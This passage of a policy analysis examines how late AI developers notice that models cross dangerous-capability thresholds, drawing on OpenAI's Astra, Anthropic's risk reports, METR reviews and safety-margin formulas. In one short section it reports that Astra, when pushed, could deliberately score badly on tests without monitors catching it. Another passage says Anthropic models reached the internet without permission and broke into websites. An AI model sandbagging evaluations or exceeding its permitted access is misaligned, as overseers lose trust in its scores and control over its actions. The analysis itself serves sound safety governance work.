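OpenAI told the public about its doubts within a day. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, so some precautions began 26 days before it confirmed that the model had reached the level. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. During those 26 days, it therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts assess the model against a well-defended browser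 and operating system.

None of OpenAI's three statements on Astra gives a level for the unreleased model from July. On 1 September the company called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level", so it had not designated the July model as Critical by then. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, also describes Astra as its first model to reach the level. OpenAI may have judged the July model to be below Critical, or it may never have classified it. If the July model had the ability, the crossing came before the breach, and OpenAI's confirmation for Astra came at least 42 days after it disclosed the incident.

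Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after the disclosure, argues that nobody should have been surprised that the models could do this. AISI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over its simulated company network. The security firm Irregular had seen the model find unknown flaws in widely used software during a test. On Epoch AI's own cybersecurity scale, the model was far above the earlier trend. If Epoch AI is right, testers had measured the ability in time, and the delay came from deciding what the measurements meant.

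Epoch AI's argument is fairly convincing for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the test results existed before the breach. It is weaker for the unreleased model, because outsiders had no scores for it. OpenAI's chief scientist also admitted that the company had underestimated the model, which suggests that measurement did lag inside the company. Epoch AI claimed only that the models could carry out an attack of this kind, which may be less than the Critical level requires. It also made the argument after the outcome was known, when the relevant test results were easier to pick out.

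Even when a developer agrees that a model has crossed a threshold, it may dispute which safeguards follow. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became OpenAI's first model to reach the High level in cybersecurity. Nolan reports that critics accused the company of skipping the required protections against a model deceiving or working against its developer. OpenAI replied that its policy required them only if the model could also act independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown.

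Astra may also make it harder to rule out abilities in later models. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it found that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. OpenAI did not report that Astra does this unprompted. But developers usually rely on low scores to show that a model is below a threshold, and they now also need evidence that the model was trying.

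### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic had to decide whether its models could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, first-rate research teams. By February 2026, its tests of AI research ability were nearly saturated. Opus 4.6 reached or came close to the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set. On another set, Anthropic had planned to rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher if it scored below 0.6, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

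In biology, Anthropic had responded to a similar loss of confidence by adding safeguards. Here it relied on other evidence, mainly a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software, and reported that none thought this more likely than not. Staff said the model could not manage a week of loosely defined work and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

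In a review published on 8 May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The lowest answer the 16 people surveyed could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so Anthropic would have got the same unanimous result if they had all privately put the chance at 40 percent. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 percent, or letting people write in any percentage.

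The result was not unanimous at first either, as five of the 16 gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of them never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Because Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied higher risk, it could correct mistakes that overstated the risk but miss those that understated it.

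The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model required the next safety level. The questions in the key table were about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR suggested neutral wording and a larger sample.

Ryan Greenblatt, who led the experiments with password-locked models, had made a related criticism of the staff survey for the previous model, Opus 4.5. Anthropic would rule out the threshold for that model if most respondents thought it could not do a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. Greenblatt objected that even if only a quarter of staff thought the model could do the job, this would be considerable evidence that it could. In the first round of the Opus 4.6 survey, nearly a third gave something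 other than the lowest answer. Greenblatt also wanted Anthropic to publish the exact questions and to give respondents more than a week or two with the model before surveying them.

Both METR and Greenblatt agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about the models they reviewed, but largely for reasons that were not in Anthropic's published case. METR relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a field of research. Evidence from public use is not available before a release. METR's review also did not cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a month before the review came out.

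METR's most important objection was to the question itself. Staff could truthfully answer that a model was no substitute for a junior colleague even if it greatly sped up research, for instance by writing the code and running the experiments while people decided what to study.

Staff opinions are also a poor measure of the speed-up. In the February survey, estimates of the productivity gain from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30 to 700 percent. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls from October in which staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and many quick experiments lead nowhere.

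Anthropic has since tried a more detailed measure. According to Globaia, a group that publishes charts of global trends, the company divided its work on models into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate each month how much of each task AI was doing. The share of tasks in which Claude did most of the work, with a person approving the result, rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. When Anthropic checked the ratings, two staff members judging the same task gave the same rating only 35 percent of the time. Claude's ratings matched staff ratings exactly 59 percent of the time and came within one level 97 percent of the time. Such a measure can reveal a trend that a yes-or-no survey would miss, but it relies on Anthropic's own model to rate how much work that model does.

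### METR's estimate for October 2026

On 14 August Anthropic published a risk report covering the period up to 15 July. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in the report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa adds that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which METR read. Its central estimate of the speedup there was just below twofold. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above twofold.

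Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. Readers of the public version learned whether Anthropic had judged the threshold crossed, but not how close the decision had been.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date the risk report covered.

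METR's larger investigation of Anthropic came out the same day. A small team had worked on it for 11 weeks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team drew on benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 people. The team did not test the unreleased models itself.

The main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. For models Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when most employees got access. Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. The table shows how much the estimated speed-up depends on the method.

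| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including recent unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data, with other assumptions about how difficult the test tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2 times |

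The interval in the first row accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions in the second row fit the data about equally well. The figure calculated with other developers' models could be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025 and was partly catching up. It could also be too low if competitors' earlier models were better tuned to these tests.

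METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026, but that other factors had probably contributed a lot in late 2025. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

These numbers don't settle whether Anthropic has reached the doubling that its July 2026 threshold requires. Globaia cites a calculation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7 times if METR's central estimates are right. That is less than two, but as Cotra describes the threshold, AI does not have to cause the whole doubling.

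The choice of baseline could matter more. Anthropic's threshold uses the company's fastest earlier pace, whereas METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025. A slow stretch late in that period may have made the later increase look larger. The speed-up would be smaller if measured against a faster earlier period.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. If Anthropic applied the approach it took to biology in 2025, this uncertainty would be enough for it to treat the threshold as crossed, because none of the published estimates can rule out that the pace has at least doubled.

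The speed-up also exposed the weakness of the February survey. According to METR, it came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Progress could therefore roughly double while every employee correctly answered that the model could not replace a junior researcher. Anthropic's separate check on the pace of progress also missed the change. In February the company estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been relatively steady for about a year, but METR later found that the faster trend began around October 2025. The change would have been hard to see in only four months of data, and much of the evidence came from models that Anthropic developed afterwards.

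Outside experts had expected a smaller change. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. A developer that relied on such forecasts would have been late to decide that the threshold had been crossed.

### A strong model with no threshold to cross

In April 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, a level that required safeguards under its policy. Claude Mythos Preview was further ahead of the trend, but Anthropic's policy had no cybersecurity threshold for it to cross.

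Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, traced how Anthropic's policy treated models that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated attacks. An earlier version described the danger but said that the exact threshold and the required safeguards were "not clear at present". The version adopted in February 2026 dropped the category without settling either. Anthropic continued to test for the ability, but no result obliged it to act.

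Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release even though its own policy had no cybersecurity threshold. Without one, outsiders could not check the decision against a prior commitment, and releasing the model to everyone would not have breached a cybersecurity threshold. No one can calculate a detection lag either, because that requires a defined threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that Anthropic still left cybersecurity out of its main categories of risk in August. The same report changed the wording of several thresholds. Mowshowitz no longer expects developers to follow such documents literally. He expects a company to change the rule or find a way around it if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, and to act anyway if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far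 made good release decisions, but that companies should make real sacrifices before loosening a rule because of a model they are about to launch.

A model can also cross one developer's threshold for a danger without crossing another's. OpenAI defines its cybersecurity levels by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its level by whether the model helps with serious attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks by their chance of success and the damage each success causes. They then adjust the harm from AI for how widely the developer offers the model.

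Suppose criminals attempt one kind of attack 10,000 times a year, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage, for a total of $100 million a year. If a publicly available model raises the success rate to 3 percent, it adds $200 million in annual harm. If the developer instead gives the model only to vetted organisations, and this prevents nine-tenths of the added harm, the model adds $20 million. With a threshold of $100 million in added annual harm, the model crosses it only if released publicly, although its abilities are the same in both cases. It would cross a threshold based on ability in either case.

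A threshold based on harm is closer to what the public cares about, but the developer has to estimate how many attacks people will attempt and how well its restrictions will work. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to set a number for biology. Thresholds based on ability are easier to test, but their wording can also be hard to apply, as the argument over "all severity levels" shows.

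### How late outsiders learn about internal models

Developers usually use a new model internally before they release it, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6 and its other leading models. Outsiders seldom learn when employees started using a model, so they cannot tell how long it had been influencing the company's research before its release.

Some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which Mowshowitz thought was probably the best in the world. Anthropic described it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and it led by only 1.5 points on the company's version of the Capabilities Index, which Mowshowitz took to be about a month of progress. However, it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, so anyone tracking only released models would have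 missed the company's strongest model for research.

Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, and its August report covered events until a month before publication. If later reports have the same one-month gap, a model that employees start using just after the cut-off date would first appear in a report four to seven months later. For a model that employees start using at a random time, the average wait would be two and a half to four months. Anthropic may mention a model sooner, for example in the documents it publishes with a new release.

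OpenAI's announcement about Astra shows that disclosure can be much faster. But the public learned about its unreleased July model because of the breach, not a scheduled report.

Developers can also be slow to find out what their own models have done. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times in one evaluation and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when OpenAI's breach prompted it to review its records, which had contained the evidence all along.

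Outside evaluators sometimes get access to a model before its release. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten working days before Anthropic launched it. METR also had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It used all this to make a preliminary assessment of the model's research ability. Anthropic could review and edit the assessment before METR approved the final text.

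Without that kind of access, outsiders can misjudge the pace of progress. Mowshowitz observes that the scores of Anthropic's public models are consistent with one large jump, at Mythos Preview, and no lasting change in speed. The scores of newer internal models made a sustained acceleration look more likely, but only Anthropic and the evaluators it had let in could see them.

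## How large a safety margin must be

A developer that expects to notice a crossing late can start its precautions before a model reaches the threshold. The safety margin is how far below the threshold the precautions start, and the alert level is the measured score at that point. Precautionary classification has a similar aim, but it relies on someone judging after each test what the developer can still rule out. A developer can publish a safety margin as a number before testing the model, which lets outsiders check whether the developer kept to it.

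### The formula

Suppose ability doubles every D months, and the developer needs L months to notice that a model has reached the alert level and to put safeguards in place. In that time, ability grows by a factor of 2^(L/D). Suppose also that tests understate ability by a factor g. When the score reaches the alert level, real ability is already g times higher. By the time the safeguards work, it is g × 2^(L/D) times the alert level. The safeguards are ready in time only if this is no higher than the threshold, so:

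alert level = threshold ÷ (g × 2^(L/D))

In this example, the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours, a working week for a skilled person. D is 4 months, g is 1.5, and L is 6 months, made up of the 4-month average lag worked out above for quarterly tests and 2 months to put safeguards in place. Ability grows by a factor of 2.83 in those six months, and multiplying by 1.5 to correct for the understatement gives 4.24. The alert level is therefore 40 divided by 4.24, or about 9.4 hours. A model that scores 9.4 hours really has a horizon of about 14 hours, and at this pace the developer's models will reach 40 hours six months later.

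The same margin, expressed as time, is L + D × log₂ g. Here it is 8.3 months of progress, 2.3 of which make up for the understated scores.

An alert level of 9.4 hours is also easier to measure than a threshold of 40 hours. Between May and November 2026, METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so a developer using its tests could have checked the alert level but not the threshold. The measurement would still have been rough, since METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both the alert level and the threshold.

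### Choosing g and L

A developer can easily count poor elicitation twice, once in g and once in L. Two of the four months of detection lag come from test rounds that miss the ability. If those rounds fail because the testers prompted the model badly, correcting every score by g already accounts for the problem, and the developer should take the two months out of L, which gives an alert level of 13.3 hours. Keeping the two months and setting g to 1 instead gives 14.1 hours. The 9.4-hour figure is right only if the rounds fail for some other reason, such as broken software, too few attempts or a lack of suitable tasks.

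The value of g depends on how well the developer tests. METR found that commercial coding products did no better than its own scaffolds, which suggests that g is close to 1 for a careful tester. But AISI lengthened time horizons on cybersecurity tasks about sevenfold by giving models more tokens. A developer that tested with the smaller budget would need a g of 7, which lowers the alert level to 2 hours.

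The margin also depends on how hard other people might try to draw out the ability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that others may put far more effort into eliciting a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing the risk, so its tests have to be conservative. Google makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect anyone else to work much harder than it does. It may therefore also judge those abilities by how much its models are speeding up its own research. By this reasoning, g should be larger for weapons and hacking than for AI research.

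Some of the understatement arises only after the test, when people improve the model. In its 2024 experiments with GPT-4, METR recommended a margin for improvements made later by the developer before its next round of tests or by reckless outsiders, particularly if someone steals the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) similarly allowed a margin in case someone stole a model in the months after testing or modified it through one of the company's fine-tuning products. Anthropic added that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

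The 4-month lag is an average, and under the same assumptions about 36 percent of crossings take longer to notice. To have safeguards ready for nine crossings in ten, the developer would have to allow 8.4 months for recognition and set the alert level at about 4.4 hours.

### Jumps and faster progress

The formula assumes steady growth, but a new model can be well ahead of the trend. Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead on Epoch AI's cybersecurity scale. To allow for a jump of that size, the developer adds 7 months to L, which lowers the alert level from 9.4 hours to about 2.8 hours.

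The 7-month figure is borrowed for illustration, since a jump in cybersecurity capability may not come with an equal jump in time horizon. The estimate is also uncertain, and its interval of 3 to 13 months gives alert levels from 5.6 hours down to about 1 hour.

The doubling time matters just as much. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts it at 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, for models since 2023. METR's January figure for models since 2024 is 89 days.

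| Doubling time | Alert level | Alert level allowing for a 7-month jump |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's original paper) | 14.7 hours | 7.4 hours |
| 130.8 days (METR, since 2023) | 10.1 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 4 months (the case above) | 9.4 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 6.4 hours | 1.2 hours |

A developer that chose its margin when horizons were doubling every seven months would have set the alert at 14.7 hours. If horizons doubled every 89 days and g was 1.5, models would go from the alert level to the threshold in about two and a half months instead of the six the developer had planned for.

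### What the published frameworks assume

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. A forum post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, quotes the policy's testing rule, which required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute combines the computing used in training with gains from better methods, so a fourfold rise means that a model improves as much as it would have with four times the training compute.

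Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that pace, a sixfold buffer in effective compute covers about 9.8 months of progress, somewhat more than the 8.3 months above. If progress were twice as fast, the buffer would cover 4.9 months.

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the buffer and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, but kept the fourfold rule. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer, and it had found that quarterly testing left teams too little time to make their tests more thorough.

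The lag formula can be used to check the second reason. Suppose each round of testing has a 60 percent chance of detecting the ability and takes a month, about the time Anthropic allowed for testing and a decision. Moving from three-month to six-month intervals then raises the average lag from 4.5 months to 8. The average lag would stay at 4.5 months only if the more thorough tests raised the chance of detection to about 92 percent. The fourfold rule could prompt an earlier test, but not at ninefold growth a year, because fourfold growth would then take 7.6 months.

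The forum post criticised the change as a weakening and called for a firm commitment to test at least every six months. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team disclosed in a comment on the post that there had been "significant under-elicitation" in the company's tests. The commenter still considered the risk low because the models were so far below the thresholds. The wide margin had made up for weak testing, but it can do so only while models remain far below the thresholds.

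The 2025 version of the policy also had an early checkpoint for AI research, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By the time a model reached it, Anthropic aimed to have stronger security in place or nearly so, and would begin testing for the full threshold, the ability to replace an entry-level researcher. If that job requires handling 40-hour tasks, the checkpoint left a margin of 5 to 20 times. This covers most of the range between the worked case without a jump (4.2 times) and with one (14 times). But Anthropic did not define the threshold in hours and gave no calculation for the checkpoint.

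Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, replaced the testing schedule with regular risk reports. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. The policy does not quantify "significantly". It suggests that earlier, easier-to-measure thresholds for AI research might be sensible, but does not set any.

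Anthropic also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. The change matters for a safety margin because an early alert protects people only if the developer has committed to acting on it.

Google's framework comes closest to the reasoning behind the formula. Its "alert thresholds" are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds if faster progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. But the framework's explanation of the buffer doesn't give its size, so outsiders cannot check whether it is large enough.

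Google DeepMind has also changed what it does when a model reaches an alert threshold. Under the 2024 framework, it would pause deployment or development if safeguards were not ready, or take other steps such as adding more precise tests. Under the 2026 version, it assesses how close the model is to the capability threshold and writes a response plan. If it finds that the model is still far from that threshold and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. This is a sensible way to correct an alert threshold that was set too low, but a company under commercial pressure could keep raising it.

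OpenAI ties safeguards to the High and Critical levels themselves and states no safety margin below either one. High can serve as an early warning for Critical, but the definitions don't specify how much time separates the two. In practice, OpenAI acted early on Astra, when it had only preliminary evidence.

The European Union's Code of Practice requires a risk tier above the current model, which gives the developer a threshold to watch. The requirement does not by itself determine how far above the model that tier must be. The six-monthly updates do not guarantee recent tests either, because an updated report can still rely on old ones.

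| Policy | Number | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Sixfold buffer; tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | Three-month tests would catch better fine-tuning and tools |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | Tests after a fourfold rise or six months; no fixed buffer | More thorough tests; too little known to set a buffer |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Reports every three to six months; no fixed buffer | Too early to specify future tests in detail |
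| Google, version 3.1 | None for the buffer | The alert should come before the next assessment could miss a crossing |
| OpenAI, 2025 | None in the rules for High and Critical | None in those rules |

None of these policies derives the size of its safety margin from a rate of progress, a detection lag and an elicitation gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. It also found that all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. A developer that has not defined this has no basis for deciding how often its safeguards may be late.

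### The cost of acting early

Wide margins are burdensome. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20 percent. If a developer allowed for a 7-month jump that never came, it would run such monitoring seven months early, using extra computing equal to about 1.4 months of the computing it monitors. Filters would also block some legitimate work during that time. Karnofsky argues that burdensome safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cause, including the harm from delaying useful applications, and calls this a high bar.

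A developer that acts early may also fall behind one that waits. Anterola and colleagues warn that if one company adopts weaker conditions for triggering safeguards, others come under pressure to match it. They propose common minimum thresholds, which would relieve some of that pressure, as would a common minimum margin.

Frequent alerts could also erode trust. By design, a model at the alert level is well short of the threshold, so a developer that announced a dangerous model at every alert would usually be wrong. An alert level can even become so low that it is no longer informative. METR estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It would already have set off an alert set at 1.2 hours, and staff who had worked under that alert ever since might well ignore it.

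Part of the answer is to make clear that an alert is a forecast that models may cross the threshold before safeguards are ready. It becomes a false alarm only if somebody treats it as proof of a crossing. The US Air Force's 111 false alerts before the Soviet bomb did little harm because each led only to further checks. OpenAI's early warning about Astra was right, though one case is little evidence of how often such warnings will be right.

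The response can also depend on its cost. Karnofsky would have developers adopt cheap, quick measures as soon as a risk seems even somewhat plausible. A developer could start building expensive safeguards at 9.4 hours and switch them on at 13.3 hours, two months later in the worked case. It would pay for the preparation early but avoid two months of blocked work and extra computing.

The right margin depends on how much harm being late would do. An extra month of margin wastes a month of safeguards if they would have been ready in time anyway, and prevents a month of exposure if they would have been late. Adding months is worthwhile until the expected waste from another month equals the expected harm it would prevent. The table shows the results of this rule for the worked case without a jump.

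| Cost of an unprotected month, compared with a month of unneeded safeguards | Share of crossings to be ready for | Months to allow (L) | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 5.0 | 11.2 hours |
| 9 times | 90% | 10.4 | 4.4 hours |
| 99 times | 99% | 17.6 | 1.3 hours |

Using the average lag as the safety margin, as the 9.4-hour alert does, makes sense only if a month without needed safeguards is about 1.8 times as bad as a month of unneeded ones. That ratio is surely too low for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it may be about right for a threshold whose crossing would do modest and reversible harm.

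A developer that finds its margin too restrictive can also narrow it by testing more often. In the worked case, switching from quarterly to monthly rounds cuts the average lag from 4 months to 1.7 and raises the alert level from 9.4 hours to 14. The developer pays for more tests but can use its models for longer before the extra safeguards begin.

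## Rules that still work when a crossing is noticed late

If the safety margin was too small, a model may cross the threshold and people may start using the ability before the developer knows. Rules that take effect when the developer recognizes a crossing do nothing during that time. Other rules still help, either because something else triggers them or because they let the developer act quickly once it finds out.

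### Triggers known in advance

A developer knows how much computing a training run will use long before it knows what the model can do. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text in force since July 2026. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that mark or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The Act requires this early notice because companies allocate computing before training starts, according to *Recital 112*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya.

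Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* says the developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply whatever the tests find, so delays in testing, elicitation or judgment don't postpone them. If Heron, the invented model, had been large enough, its developer would have had to protect it from the day it gained its dangerous ability. The developer may argue that a model above the mark poses no systemic risk, but must substantiate the claim, much as in precautionary classification.

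However, the trigger doesn't show which dangerous ability a model has. Heron's developer would have known to guard the model against theft but not to add filters for biology.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of ability, because developers keep finding more efficient methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If an ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, developers could reach it with 10²⁵ in about two years at the slow rate and in less than seven months at the fast one. After that, a model with the ability could stay below the European trigger.

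Extra computing at run time can have the same effect. In an example from *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or generates many answers. None of the compute-based laws the paper compares imposes any duty based on run-time computing. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that the small model can keep much of the larger one's performance, and that companies do not always track exactly how much computing they used.

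Fine-tuning leaves another gap. Under European guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A company could therefore add a dangerous skill to a downloaded model and stay far below the limit.

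Experts disagree about whether the trigger should rise or fall over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would raise it so that it covers only a few leading systems, while *The Closing Window* would lower it as dangerous models become cheaper to train. The right direction depends on the danger. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen remains dangerous however many better models exist, so the trigger has to fall. A trigger that rises with the frontier makes more sense if the main worry is an attacker with a better model than the defenders have.

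The Commission can change the compute threshold or designate a model below it as a systemic risk. But somebody has to recognize the danger before the Commission can designate the model, so designation can also come late. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that laws should cover models with dangerous capabilities and add revenue and spending tests to include very large developers. A company knows its revenue in advance, as it does its compute, but revenue is an even less reliable guide to a model's ability.

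### Safeguards that are ready before anyone needs them

If a developer starts building safeguards only after recognizing a crossing, the time spent building them adds to the delay. Heron's developer recognized the crossing on 1 July, 61 days after releasing the model. If the safeguards had then taken two months to build, the public would have used Heron without them for 123 days. If the safeguards had already been built, that period would have ended on 1 July.

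Developers plan safeguards in advance, but they can change those plans before the safeguards are needed. Anthropic's policy, for example, outlines safeguards for each capability threshold. Williams and Freund note that version 3 of the policy dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause and turned one demanding standard for protecting model weights into a recommendation for the industry. They also stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

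Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI had disabled its production safeguards for the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face. The company later tested those safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the breach. Testers often have to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, so the most dangerous moment may come inside the company, before release. During such tests, developers have to rely on isolation and monitoring to contain the model. OpenAI paused some training after the breach while it strengthened both.

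### Staged access

A developer can also limit who gets a new model first. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cybersecurity features to a small group of testers and planned a broader release with more safeguards. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review a flagged action. In software that calls the model directly, a flagged action stops the task. OpenAI already knew that Astra was dangerous in cybersecurity, but the limited release would also have limited the harm from an ability it had missed. Criminals have less chance to exploit a model when only a small group of known users has it, and the developer can contact those users or cut off their access.

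Staged access reduces harm throughout the detection lag, but it can also lengthen the lag, because a small group is unlikely to come across a rare ability. If the first group reports nothing, that may be only weak evidence that general release is safe. The developer would learn more by choosing early users with varied expertise and paying them to look for particular dangers.

The restriction also hinders defenders, as OpenAI acknowledged. A limit on customers doesn't restrict employees and automated agents inside the company, who may have been using the model for months.

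### Waiting periods

Some of the internal risk comes from using a new model to build the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws that would include a speed limit on this process. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a small version. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as experimental.

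The wait gives testers time to examine a model before it affects its successors. It allows about one round of tests, since METR needs at least one to two weeks per round. With the 60 percent chance of detection assumed earlier, one round would miss four crossings in ten. Amodei suggests that a law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Testers could then run four to six two-week rounds and detect at least 97 percent of crossings, if the rounds were independent. If each round had only a 30 percent chance of revealing an ability, they would detect 76 to 88 percent.

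A waiting period is useless if nobody tests the model during it. Heron's first test round began 42 days after the model crossed the threshold, so a 14-day wait would have ended with no new information. Even a 90-day wait would have ended on 30 May, 11 days before volunteers first succeeded.

Anthropic's rule also covers only one use of the model, so it does not itself prevent the company from selling the model or using it for other internal work during those 14 days. Someone must decide whether a model advances the frontier, and the 14 days begin only after training, when staff may already have used earlier versions.

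Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control, the waits would delay this by at most 84 days. The delay could be shorter because he assumes no progress during a wait, when researchers can in fact continue working with the previous model.

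*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect with a simulation of AI progress. Lifland stresses that the median results, shown below, are highly uncertain. The figures for the waits assume that the leading developer applies the waits throughout a period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
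|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3½ to 5 months |

Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Lifland's simulation suggests that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks the actual delay is slightly longer. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models once they reach a capability threshold. Like a training-compute trigger, such a cap could apply before anyone noticed that a model had crossed a threshold.

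### Testing released models again

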